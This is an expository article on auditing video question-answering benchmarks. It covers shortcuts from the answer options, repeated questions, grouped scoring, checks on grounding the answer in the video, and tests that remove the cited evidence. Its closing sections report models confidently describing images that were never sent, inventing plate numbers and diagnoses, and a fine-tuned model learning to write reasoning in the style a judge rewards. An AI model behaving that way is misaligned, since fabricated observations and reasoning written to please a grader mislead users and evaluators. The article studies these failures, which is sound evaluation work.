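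### How options give answers away

The attackers, given only the options, beat chance by a statistically significant margin on 78 of the 115 benchmarks, and by as much as 63 points. One of the clearest cases is ExAct, where the model must choose the expert comment that fits a recording of a physical skill. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly on 240 of 300 questions (80%) without seeing the question or the video, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.2% with the video.

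One ExAct question, about a ball being thrown, shows how this can happen. Four of its options give "the player" advice and a reason for it. The fifth, which is correct, refers to "the participant" and gives no reason. Such differences are likely when the correct answer and the wrong options have different authors. Piercy and colleagues point out that the field relies heavily on AI-written wrong options because complex video datasets without multiple-choice questions are expensive to build.

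A developer can check for such clues by giving a strong model the options alone. Changing the order of the options tests whether a model tends to choose certain letters. In Al-Ratrout and colleagues' study of television characters, InternVL2-8B chose E for 42% of the questions, although E was correct for only 24%.

Overall accuracy can hide this instability. When Song and colleagues put the options in eight different orders, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy varied by a median of five points across 70 benchmarks, but its chosen answer changed on a median of 37% of the questions. Stronger models may be less sensitive to option order. Piercy and colleagues found that reordering the options changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any of six benchmarks.

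### Repeated questions

At the third level, attackers can use other questions from the same benchmark and their answers. The simplest attacker finds the most similar earlier question and copies its answer if the two are similar enough. TimeScope, a benchmark of long videos, has a question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. It appears once for a three-minute video and once for an hour-long one, with the same options and answer. The best attacker scored about 41% on TimeScope using only the question and options, and about 89% once it could use other questions. The reference model scored 52.6% with the video.

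In an ordinary test, a model never receives the answers to other questions, so it cannot use this shortcut unless it has already trained on part of the benchmark. Repetition causes a more general problem, which is that a benchmark contains less information than its number of questions suggests. Song and colleagues estimate how much less with the Vendi score. They first calculate a similarity for every pair of questions i and j,

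K(i, j) = (similarity of the videos) × (similarity of the questions)

and then take the eigenvalues λ of the matrix K/n, where n is the number of questions:

effective size = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The effective size of 200 questions is 200 if they have nothing in common, 1 if they are all identical, and 2 if they form two unrelated groups of 100 identical questions. The median benchmark had an effective size of 32 for every 200 questions. If 200 questions carried only as much information as 32 independent ones, the standard error of a 50% score would rise from 3.5 to 8.8 points. The true loss of information is probably smaller, because the embeddings used to measure similarity tend to be somewhat similar even for unrelated videos.

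Near-copies made up at least half of the questions in 63 benchmarks. They create a shortcut when the answers repeat too, but they are not always a fault. In TVBench, 90% of the sampled questions were near-copies, but their answers differ, so copying an earlier answer does not help much. TVBench survived all five levels.

### Taking the options away

VideoEval-Pro, a long-video benchmark that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks for short written answers because guessing and language priors inflate multiple-choice scores. Its questions seem to require much of the video. In Song and colleagues' audit, which used them in multiple-choice form, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 55% with 32 frames to 76% with 512. The multiple-choice form still failed the audit's test with captions, which gave a score of 48%, higher than the reference model's 45% with 32 frames.

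Scores usually fall when the answer options are removed, partly because models can no longer pick the right one by luck. The table shows how Gemini 3.6 Flash did in Piercy and colleagues' tests. The third column applies the correction for guessing from the blind tests. For the next two columns, a language model rated each written answer from 0 to 100 against the correct option's text, and answers rated at least 80 counted as correct. For the last column, another model matched each written answer to the nearest option.

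| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Written, Claude as judge | Written, GPT as judge | Written, matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 83.4% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 75.8% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 78.8% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 74.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
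| *Video-MME-v2* | 68.2% | 63.5% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

On QBench-Video, losing lucky guesses accounts for the whole difference. On the other benchmarks, a gap remains after the correction, though much of it may come from the scoring. In the extreme case, EgoSchema, the correct options are long sentences, and a written answer can describe the right activity without covering everything in them. The judges marked fewer than a third of the written answers correct, but matching those answers to the options gave 73.9% accuracy.

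A figure for the gap between multiple-choice and written scores means little without the judge and the passing grade. Changing the judge moved the score of the same set of answers by up to 11.9 points. The passing grade had a larger effect. The average gap across all the systems tested was 13.0 points when an answer needed a rating of 50 to pass and 42.2 points when it needed 90.

### Whose outfits?

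Al-Ratrout and colleagues used written answers as one of several checks on whether models can follow a named person through a video. On their multiple-choice questions about the order of a character's outfits in *The Big Bang Theory*, three open models scored 23 to 38%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.2%. The researchers then put another character's name in the question without changing the video or options.

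The open models changed their answers in only 14 to 31% of cases, and even less often on two other series. They changed their answers more often when the new character was of a different gender. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 43% of those cases, compared with 17% when the gender was the same. Doubling its input from 16 to 32 frames raised its accuracy by nearly nine points but did not make it more sensitive to the name.

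This is good evidence that the models mostly ignored the name, but they may still have used the video, which raised InternVL2-8B's score by 19 points. If the options list one character's clothes in different orders, a model can look for those clothes without knowing who wears them. The true order for the new character may also be missing from the options, in which case a model that follows the name has no correct answer to switch to.

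When models had to describe the outfits in their own words, the open models' scores fell by 18 to 25 points and Gemini's by 12. Much of this drop is again because models could no longer gain points by guessing. After correcting for guessing, the multiple-choice scores are close to the written-answer scores for both Qwen (21.5% and 19.2%) and Gemini (51.5% and 49.0%). Only InternVL2-8B still shows a clear drop, from 22.5% to 13.0%.

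The written scores included half credit for partly correct answers. None of the open models' 151 answers was fully correct, compared with 14 of Gemini's 52. Most errors by LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and InternVL2-8B were descriptions of outfits that matched none in the reference answer.

### Revealing the options late

A video agent calls tools over several steps to search a video. The answer options might help it decide where to look, or it might search just as well without them and use them only to choose its answer. Piercy and colleagues separated these possibilities with a method they call option-delayed replay.

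The agent receives the question without the options and searches until it is ready to answer. Software saves the question, every tool call and every result. It can then restore the agent's record at any step and add the options, without repeating the earlier searches. If the agent took nine steps, a midway replay keeps the first four and lets it continue searching with the options. A last-step replay keeps all nine and lets it only choose an answer. For comparison, the agent also does the task as ordinary multiple choice, with the options from the start.

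The researchers, who work at OnDeck AI, tested three agents on six benchmarks. Deep Video Discovery searches captions of the video, while Active Video Perception works directly from the video. The third agent, Gaia, is a closed system, and the researchers do not disclose its design. These are the results for LVBench.

| Agent | Options from the start | Options midway | Options at the last step | Written answer matched to an option |
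|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 82.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| Deep Video Discovery | 73.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| Active Video Perception | 76.3% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |

Across all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, last-step accuracy was within 3.4 points of accuracy on ordinary multiple choice. The agents had found nearly everything they needed without the options, so most of the advantage of multiple choice comes when the agent picks its answer. When the options appeared midway, agents searched for clips somewhat more often and inspected frames somewhat less often, but they did not stop earlier or move to different parts of the video.

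Last-step replay also did better than matching the written answer to an option in 17 of the 18 combinations, although both use the same search. This is partly because the matching program can find no fitting option, which counts as an error, while replay forces a choice. The program found no match for 19.7% of Active Video Perception's answers on LVBench. Random guesses on those would add about five points, far less than the 21-point difference. Seeing the options evidently also helps the agent interpret what it has already found.

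Replay keeps clues from the options out of the agent's search, but the final choice is as open to shortcuts as before. An agent that found nothing useful can still guess by ruling out the implausible options, as a blind model does.

### Correcting answer keys

Errors in the benchmark also distort scores. Piercy and colleagues had an outside company re-annotate all 1,549 LVBench questions. Each of the 34 annotators wrote an answer and marked the supporting part of the video before seeing the official answer. They judged 19 questions unanswerable and changed the official answer for 313 of the remaining 1,530, or 20.5%.

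The annotators marked a different one of the original options as correct in 94 cases and rewrote the answer's text in 219, so it does not follow that a fifth of the official answers pointed to the wrong option. Some of the original questions were plainly defective. One asked which words appear on screen and listed "RACE TO RESCUE" twice, with only one of the two marked correct.

The corrections raised scores modestly. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 84.1% to 84.9%, and Gaia from 82.2% to 86.3%. Without the video, Gemini rose from 40.7% to 41.8%, so correcting the answer keys did not make the questions harder to guess.

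### Scoring questions in groups

*Video-MME-v2* leaves its questions in multiple-choice form but scores them in groups of four. A group's score is the square of the share the model gets right, so three correct answers out of four earn

(3/4)² = 0.56

instead of 0.75. Two correct answers earn 0.25 and one earns about 0.06. A lucky guess on an isolated question is thus worth little, while a model that gets a whole group right keeps full credit.

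Group scores look much lower than ordinary accuracy even when a model's errors follow no pattern. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its expected group score is

p² + p(1 − p)/4

In Piercy and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 68.2% of the individual questions correctly, for which this formula gives about 52%. Its official group score was 51.5%. The drop of almost 17 points is therefore roughly what squaring would produce, and is not by itself a sign of inconsistent understanding. (Random choice earns 3.5% officially but would earn about 4.4% under the squared rule, so the benchmark seems to score some groups more strictly.)

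The same caution applies to Al-Ratrout and colleagues' strictest measure, the number of episodes for which a model answers every question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this for one of 20 episodes, and the open models for none. Each episode has five to eight questions, so if Gemini's 61.2% accuracy applied independently to each question, we would expect it to answer every question correctly for about one episode.

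### Removing the questions that models can guess

Another repair is to delete every question that a model can answer by a shortcut. To build Video-Index, Song and colleagues screened 381,614 questions from 112 benchmarks. They dropped a question if Qwen3-VL-8B answered it from the options, from the text or from one frame, or if the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B answered it from 32 frames, shuffled or in order. This removed 76% of the distinct questions. They chose 840 of the hardest remaining questions after Claude Opus 5 had checked the answers against the frames.

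The screen removes many good questions too. A question that a small model answers from frames in the right order may simply be easy. Luck also plays a large part, because five independent guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer with probability

1 − (3/4)^5 ≈ 76%

The guesses are not independent, since one model makes three of them and a closely related model makes the other two. But the figure shows that this kind of screen would discard most questions even if none had a shortcut.

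The remaining questions are a more serious problem. A model that cannot answer a question often gives the same wrong answer every time. If a developer keeps only the questions that a model got wrong, that model will score close to zero on them in a retest, while random guessing would score 25%. Similar models give many of the same wrong answers, so they will also score badly. Their low scores then come partly from how the developer chose the questions, as in Lim and colleagues' audit.

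Video-Index shows the size of this effect, because Song and colleagues also tested the models on about 830 unscreened questions from the same kinds of benchmarks.

| Model | Unscreened questions | Video-Index | Video-Index without the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.4% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| Molmo2-8B | 58.8% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 56.8% | 21.3% |

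Chance on Video-Index is 29.7%, and all nine open models scored below it even with the video. Of the four models in the table, Qwen3-VL-8B, which did much of the screening, had the largest drop in score. InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B, which had no part in the screening, dropped almost as much. Claude Opus 5 led Molmo2-8B by eight points on the unscreened questions and by 38 on Video-Index. Some of the larger lead probably reflects real ability on hard questions, but the screening put small open models in particular at a disadvantage. Claude also checked the answers, which may have favored questions whose evidence it could recognize.

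Screening can introduce a new clue as well. People who answered Video-Index questions without the video scored 17.5%, also well below chance, so the obvious answer is wrong unusually often. A model that learned to avoid that answer would gain an advantage without watching the video.

Video-Index can still measure something useful. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% when it could use tools to inspect the videos and 18.7% without them, so most of the questions can be answered from the footage. People scored 55.0% with the video. But a low score on a screened benchmark is convincing only alongside a score on an unscreened one, and preferably for a model unrelated to those used for screening. Pairs of nearly identical videos avoid this problem because their design makes the answers hard to guess, without relying on a particular model's mistakes.

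### Training on questions that need the video

Zhang and colleagues applied a similar filter to training data. They started with 263,071 questions about images and videos, gave each one to GPT-5-mini without its image or video, and kept the 69.1% that it got wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on Video-MME, VideoMMMU and MMVU.

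| Frames at test time | Before training | Trained on all questions | Trained on filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| 32 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

The model trained on the filtered data scored up to 6.2 points higher than the one trained on the full data. Part of that gap arose because training on the full data lowered the model's score, and the filtered data improved on the original model by only 2.2 to 2.4 points.

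The comparison may also reflect differences other than the choice of questions. The model trained on all the data is Video-R1, an existing model whose developers used supervised training before reinforcement learning. Its largest drop was on MMVU, where it scored 53.2% with 64 frames, compared with 62.6% for the original model. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training scored 55.4% on MMVU, so supervised training could have caused much of the drop.

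Two further comparisons would help show whether the improvement comes from training on visual questions. One would train on a random 69.1% of the data with the same method. The other would match the two sets for difficulty, since questions that GPT-5-mini fails without a picture are probably harder in general. The filtered model improved on the original by 1.6 to 3.2 points on benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer without the video, about the same as on the benchmarks as a whole. If the training had mainly taught the model to rely more on the video, the gain should have been larger on those questions.

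## Asking the model where in the video the evidence is

Most of the tests described so far score only the answer. In a temporal grounding test, the model must also name the interval of the video that contains the evidence, and in some tests it must also identify where in the picture the evidence appears. If a model says that a climber relies on a rope but points to an interval with no rope in it, a tester has reason to doubt that the answer came from the video. Users can also jump to the interval to check the answer themselves.

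### Measuring the overlap

Testers compare the model's interval with one that a person marked. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the time the two intervals share by the total time they cover. Intersection over prediction (IoP) divides the shared time by the length of the model's interval.

Suppose an annotator marked 40 to 50 seconds and the model predicted 44 to 56. The intervals share the 6 seconds from 44 to 50, and together they cover the 16 seconds from 40 to 56. The model's interval is 12 seconds long, so

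IoU = 6/16 = 0.375

IoP = 6/12 = 0.5

Whether this prediction counts as right depends on the benchmark. It would pass a test that requires an IoP of at least 0.5 or an IoU above 0.3, but fail one that requires an IoU of 0.5.

If the model had predicted only the second from 45 to 46, its IoP would be 1 and its IoU 0.1. A high score is reasonable if one second of footage is enough to justify the answer, but IoP also favors very short guesses. IoU penalizes any mismatch in length. As Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026), in *Your VLM Already Knows When*, point out, a predicted interval of length W cannot have an IoU above

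min(W, g) / max(W, g)

with an event of length g, however well the model centers it. To reach 0.5, the prediction must be between half and twice as long as the event.

Joint scoring gives credit for a question only if the answer is correct and the overlap is large enough, so a joint score can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same questions.

### Right answers with the wrong interval

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao et al., 2023) introduced NExT-GQA, a benchmark that labels NExT-QA's questions about causes and sequences with the time intervals that contain the evidence. Annotators marked 10,531 intervals, averaging about 7 seconds, in videos of about 40 seconds. Grounded accuracy is the share of questions for which a model answers correctly and picks an interval with an intersection over prediction (IoP) of at least 0.5.

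FrozenBiLM, the most accurate model they tested, answered 69% of the questions correctly, but its grounded accuracy was only 16%. People, tested on a tenth of the questions, scored 93% and 82%. So the model gave the right interval for about 23% of its correct answers, while people did so for 88% of theirs. Frame sampling doesn't explain the difference, because the 32 frames each model received covered nearly all the marked moments.

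However, Xiao and colleagues derived each interval from the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much the model draws on each frame, rather than asking the model for one. They took the point with the highest weight and extended the interval around it. For several models this produced very short intervals. One of these models had an average IoP of 25% and an average IoU of 3%.

The paper's random baseline has a grounded accuracy of 1.7%, which makes 16% look respectable. But the baseline's average IoP and IoU are both 21.1%, which is what a program would get by naming the whole video every time. A fairer comparison for short intervals is a single random moment, which would fall inside the marked evidence about 21% of the time. A model with 69% accuracy that picked its moments this way would reach

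0.69 × 0.21 ≈ 15%

FrozenBiLM's 16% is hardly better, so its attention weights were little help in locating the evidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that most of the models' answers are not based on the relevant footage. The peak of attention may also be a poor guide to which footage a model used.

Researchers still use this joint score. It is the main measure in *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026), which presents a model trained to choose an interval for each question. In the paper's examples, earlier methods chose similar intervals for different questions about the same video, a sign that they were not using the question to choose the interval.

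### Requiring the time and the place

*VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asks models directly for their evidence. Its 500 open-ended questions cover 138 videos that average 11 minutes. Many questions depend on small objects or on something visible for only a moment. The answers are numbers, single words or fixed phrases, so a program can grade them without a language model as judge.

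The benchmark has five levels. At the first, the model receives the video and a text hint with the time and place of the evidence. At the second, the hint gives only the time, and at the third there is no hint, as in ordinary video question answering. At the fourth, the model must answer correctly without hints and also give the time interval of the evidence with an IoU above 0.3. The fifth also requires the model to draw boxes around the relevant objects, at moments the testers specify, with an average IoU above 0.3.

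| Model | Hint: time and place | Hint: time | No hint | Answer and time right | Answer, time and place right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 40.0% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 14.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.0% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 23.6% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 25.4% | 18.0% | 10.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.0% | 20.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
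| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4% | 21.4% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| People (50 questions) | | | 67.6% | 63.5% | 55.8% |

Gemini-3.7-Flash, the best of the 19 models at every level, answered 124 questions correctly. For 71 of these it also gave an acceptable time interval, and for nine of those 71 it gave acceptable boxes too. Some of its other correct answers could not have earned credit for intervals or boxes, because only 442 questions have marked intervals and only 320 have both. On the questions with the necessary annotations, it scored 16.1% for answer and interval together, and 2.8% for answer, interval and boxes.

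The low accuracy without hints is weak evidence about performance on ordinary questions, because the annotators set out to expose weaknesses in video models and could query Gemini models while they wrote. The differences between levels are more informative. Gemini-3.7-Flash found an acceptable time interval for more than half of the questions it answered correctly, but hardly ever found the right part of the picture. Strict thresholds don't fully explain this. When Meng and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.1, Gemini-3-Pro's score for answer, time and place rose only from 1.0% to 3.4%.

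Strict thresholds produce some odd failures. One marked event lasts 0.04 seconds, and a model gave the interval from 135 to 137 seconds, which includes it. The IoU is 0.04/2, or 0.02, so the prediction fails even though it would take a viewer to the right place.

Requiring evidence should remove some lucky answers. Gemini-3-Pro answered 6.8% of the questions correctly with no pictures or sound, so guesses could account for up to 40% of its 17.0% accuracy. But Meng and colleagues asked for the answer, the interval and the boxes in separate prompts. A model could guess the answer in response to one prompt and find the scene the question describes in response to another, and the joint score would count both as right.

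They also tried asking for everything in one response, using 100 of the questions. Gemini-3-Pro's score for answer and time fell from 10% to 7%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell from 9% to 7%. These drops amount to three questions and two questions, too few to show how much the separate prompts matter.

In another experiment, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy rose from 17.0% to 21.6% when it received only the marked stretches of video, and to 41.2% when it also received close-ups of the marked regions. Finding a small detail within the picture was apparently a bigger obstacle than finding the right moment, though the model still got most questions wrong with the close-ups.

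### Events that last less than a second

Each of the 1,000 questions in *Moment-Video* depends on an event such as a ball changing direction or a button flashing on a screen. Annotators timed the decisive events for 300 of the questions. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 87.7% lasted a second or less.

The best of 34 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for people on a sample of 200 questions. Much of its lead may come from ByteDance's own video processing, whose details are not public. When it was limited to one frame per second and at most 64 frames, as most of the other models were, its accuracy fell to 24.0%.

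Missing frames cause only some of the errors. Gemini-3.1-Pro improved from 26.9% to 38.3% when it received five frames per second instead of one. But when two reviewers examined the frames that four open models received at eight frames per second, they judged them sufficient for 278 to 291 of the 300 audited questions, depending on the model. The models still answered only 21 to 32% of those questions correctly.

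The researchers also asked three models when each decisive event happened. The models' average F1 score, which balances missed events against false ones, was below 15%, and none located every event for more than 10% of the questions. This test is extremely strict, because a match required an IoU of 0.5. If a model gets the length g of an event exactly right but its interval is d seconds too early or too late, then

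IoU = (g − d) / (g + d)

This reaches 0.5 only if d is at most a third of g. For a 0.54-second event, the error can be at most 0.18 seconds, less than the time between three consecutive frames at that sampling rate, so a model could see the event clearly and still fail.

The models' answers were 13 to 16 points more accurate on questions for which they had located every event. Finding the evidence may have helped them answer, or events that are easy to locate may also be easy to understand.

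### Intervals that models can guess

A model can guess an interval too. In *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) showed this for moment retrieval, the task of finding the part of a video that matches a sentence. They used two popular datasets, Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions, and built three baselines that never received the video.

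The simplest baseline ignored both the video and the sentence, and chose the most typical start and length in the training data. Another predicted the interval from the sentence's first verb, because in Charades-STA people tend to open things at the start of a video and leave at the end. The third was a neural network trained on whole sentences and their intervals. The verb baseline beat several published video models on Charades-STA, and the network came close to the best model on ActivityNet Captions.

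Otani and colleagues then cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them. This moves the evidence, so a model that follows it should move its interval too. On ActivityNet Captions, 2D-TAN, one of the best models at the time, gave exactly the same interval after shuffling for 67.9% of the queries. Shuffling also had little effect on a second model, SCDM, on that dataset, but SCDM's accuracy fell sharply on Charades-STA, so it was using the video there.

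Those models had learned the patterns of each dataset from its training data. A general-purpose model without that training has less information to guess from, though it can still guess that someone leaves near the end. Guessing is also harder in longer videos. In Charades-STA, a typical example is an 8-second event in a 30-second video. To reach an IoU of 0.5, a guesser who knows the event's length but not its position must start within 2.7 seconds of the true start. That is a range of 5.3 seconds out of 22 possible ones, so the chance of success is at most about 24%. For the same event in an 11-minute video, the chance is about 1.3%, even with *VideoZeroBench*'s lower threshold of 0.3.

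In long videos, a model can therefore guess little from position alone, but it might still guess the interval from the wording of a question, for example if the question mentions the final scene. Meng and colleagues' test without pictures or sound covers only the answers. A similar test for intervals would show how much of the 14.2% score for answer and time depends on having the video.

People also disagree about where an event begins and ends. Otani and colleagues had five new annotators mark the interval for each of about 2,300 queries. A randomly chosen annotator's interval matched the original, with an IoU above 0.5, for 42.8% of the Charades-STA queries and 35.4% of those from ActivityNet Captions. 2D-TAN scored higher than people on the latter, at 44.8%, even though it mostly ignored the video. When the researchers used the most typical of the new annotations as the reference, people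 scored 66.8% and 52.3%, well ahead of the models. Since even these human scores are far from 100%, a moderate score on such a benchmark can be close to the practical limit.

Errors in the benchmarks add to the disagreement. *TimeLens* (2025) found many wrong timestamps and poorly written queries in existing benchmarks, and correcting them greatly changed how models ranked.

### Seeing an event but misreporting its time

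A model that recognized the event can also give a wrong interval. When Huang and colleagues asked InternVL2-8B for the start and end times of events in Charades-STA, it reached an IoU of 0.5 for only 3.76% of the queries. Otani and colleagues had obtained 10.77% on the same dataset by drawing intervals at random.

Huang and colleagues then asked the same model an easier question, without further training. Their software takes 12 short, five-frame clips from across the video and asks the model whether each shows the event. It ranks the clips by the probability the model assigns to "yes", looks more closely around the top three, and returns an 8-second interval centered on the point with the highest probability. This raised the score from 3.76% to 53.39%. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved from 28.41% to 56.77%.

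The comparison is not quite fair, because 8 seconds is the average event length in the dataset's training data, and the models did not have that information when they had to name the times themselves. But an 8-second interval placed at random would succeed at most about a quarter of the time, so most of InternVL2-8B's improvement must come from what it recognized in the frames.

The model's yes-or-no answers alone would not have been enough. In one check on 3,600 clips, it answered "no" for 88% of them and "yes" for only about a quarter of the clips that showed the event. It still gave "yes" a higher probability for clips that showed the event than for those that didn't, so ranking the clips by probability provided information missing from both the answers and the timestamps.

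High confidence does not mean the timestamps are correct either. For three models trained to locate events, 77 to 80% of wrong predictions had low entropy, meaning the model put most of its probability on the numbers it wrote.

Du, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the many small components that each calculate their own attention weights. They blocked one head at a time from linking the words of the query to the video and measured how much worse the model's intervals became. Only a few heads made much difference. These heads concentrated on the correct interval while the model processed the query, but their attention shifted to other eye-catching parts of the video while it wrote the timestamps.

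To recover the lost information, Du and colleagues cropped the video to the interval the heads had marked and asked the model again. This raised the average IoU by at most 3.5 points across three models and three datasets. The improvement is small given the claim in the paper's title that models know when an event happened. Either the heads often mark the wrong interval, or the drift in attention explains only some of the errors.

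A wrong interval is therefore weak evidence that a model did not watch the video, at least when the model has to write the times as numbers. Asking it to choose between clips would test whether it recognizes the event without requiring it to report a time.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

A model can cite the correct interval without having used it to answer. For example, it could guess from the question that the climber relies on a rope and only afterward find a moment when a rope is visible. A tester can check whether the answer depends on the cited evidence by removing that evidence and seeing whether the answer changes.

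Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, did this with small models of two to three billion parameters. They trained the models to reason in steps, each of which cites a short time span and a box in the picture. Each model first answered normally. It then answered again with the cited boxes blacked out, and once more with boxes of the same size blacked out at random positions in the same frames. The random boxes are necessary because any black patch can disturb a model. The result is the cite gap:

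cite gap = share of correct answers lost without the cited boxes − share lost without the random boxes

If the answers depend on the cited evidence, the gap should be clearly positive. The researchers used NExT-QA and CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects. In another version, software tracked the objects named in the reasoning and blacked them out in every frame.

| What the testers blacked out | Correct answers lost | Lost with same-size boxes elsewhere |
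|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, CLEVRER | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Cited boxes, NExT-QA | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Named objects in every frame, NExT-QA | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On CLEVRER, the cited boxes mattered about twice as much as random ones. On NExT-QA, they made almost no difference, and an ordinary grounding check would not have revealed this. The cited boxes on NExT-QA matched those of an object detector 60 to 62% of the time, compared with 17 to 19% for random boxes. (The training data came from a detector of the same family. By hand, the researchers judged 52% of the boxes to be on the right object.)

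The probable reason is that the same objects appear in most of the frames. A citation covered about two of the 16 frames, while the software found the named objects in 14 of them on average. If a white dog is hidden in two frames, the model can still see it in the other twelve. Blacking out the objects everywhere had a much larger effect, so some answers depended on the objects but not on the frames the model had cited.

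Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge that a small gap has two explanations. The model may not use the cited box, or it may use it but find the same information elsewhere when the box is gone. When the cited boxes were gone, the models usually cited a different part of the same frame, which fits the second explanation better.

A positive gap suggests that the cited evidence mattered, but it does not show that the models reached their answers through the steps they wrote down. On CLEVRER, models trained to answer without any written reasoning depended on the same evidence.

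The NExT-QA percentages are low partly because of the format. The models judged each option separately as right or wrong, so four of every five correct judgments were rejections, which seldom change when a box is blacked out. When the researchers counted only the correct options, the models lost 18.0% of their correct answers when the named objects were blacked out, compared with 7.6% for boxes elsewhere. The researchers tested only small models they had trained themselves, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

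The same design would work for intervals. If a model cites 40 to 50 seconds, the tester can black out those ten seconds and, in a separate run, ten seconds from another part of the video. *Moment-Video* ran a similar test, but with evidence chosen by annotators rather than by the models. Removing the frames that showed the decisive events cut Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 30.7% to 15.7%, and two other models lost 8 and 11 points. These results were compared only with those for the intact videos, so the gaps themselves may have caused some of the loss.

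Even a well-controlled removal test shows only that a model stops answering correctly when the evidence is removed. Pairs of nearly identical videos also show whether its answer changes to match different evidence.

### Reasoning that sounds visual

Some researchers instead judge a model's use of the video from its written reasoning. *Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Video Attention Score. A language model reads the reasoning, without the video, and rates how strongly the reasoning relies on visual evidence, based on cues such as references to objects, positions and observed actions. The score doesn't use attention weights, despite its name. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that it measures claimed, not verified, reliance on the video.

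In their own training results, the score was only loosely tied to accuracy. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to reason before answering, it averaged a score of 44.3 out of 100 and an accuracy of 47.3% across 11 benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were full of timestamps and visual details, raised the score to 69.7 but accuracy only to 48.9%.

Next, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format. Accuracy rose to 52.3%, while the score fell slightly to about 68. (The paper reports an overall score of 61.5, but its scores for the two groups of benchmarks average 68.0.) The original model was right 51.9% of the time when it answered directly, with no reasoning for a judge to rate.

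The fine-tuning may have made the model look more carefully, but it did teach the model to write in the style the judge rewards. A model could get a high score by describing a red rope at 42 seconds in a video that contains no rope, because the judge has no footage to check the description against.

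## Withholding the video without saying so

A model can also describe a red rope when it has received no video. To test for this, researchers leave out the video but ask the question as if they had attached it, then check whether the model says the video is missing. In a blind baseline, testers usually tell the model that there is no video and count correct answers, so "a rope" earns credit. In this test, the same answer fails unless the model adds that it has no video and is guessing.

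Inputs sometimes go missing because an upload fails or software drops a file between two steps. A user who then receives a confident description has little reason to doubt it. Most of the evidence concerns still images, and the few results for video are more mixed.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model never received. It distinguishes this from a hallucination, in which the model adds false details to a real input, such as an extra person in a photograph. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself, and the answer it bases on that input may still be correct.

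Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, birds, license plates and floor plans. Every question refers to an image that isn't provided. The researchers added "Answer based on the image" to a few questions that could pass for general ones, such as what phase the moon is in, and gave no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt.

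mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that mention the missing image or express doubt

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers over 60% of the time on average. Some newer versions did worse than older ones. With 200 questions, the standard error of a 60% rate is about 3.5 percentage points, but each category has only ten questions, which is too few to say much about any one of them.

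The invented details were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342" and exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When the researchers asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rates rose further when the researchers added a common evaluation instruction telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages for 90 to 100% of the questions. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than the interfaces that developers use, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed most of that difference. Both additions imply that an image exists, so the higher rates partly measure how strongly the prompt's implications influence a model. The rate without them better indicates how a model responds when a user forgets to attach a file.

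Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from medical images they hadn't provided, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its answers were more often diseases than normal results, and melanoma and heart attacks were among the common diagnoses. The wording of the request may partly explain this. The researchers told the model there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, and people mostly ask for a diagnosis when they suspect something is wrong.

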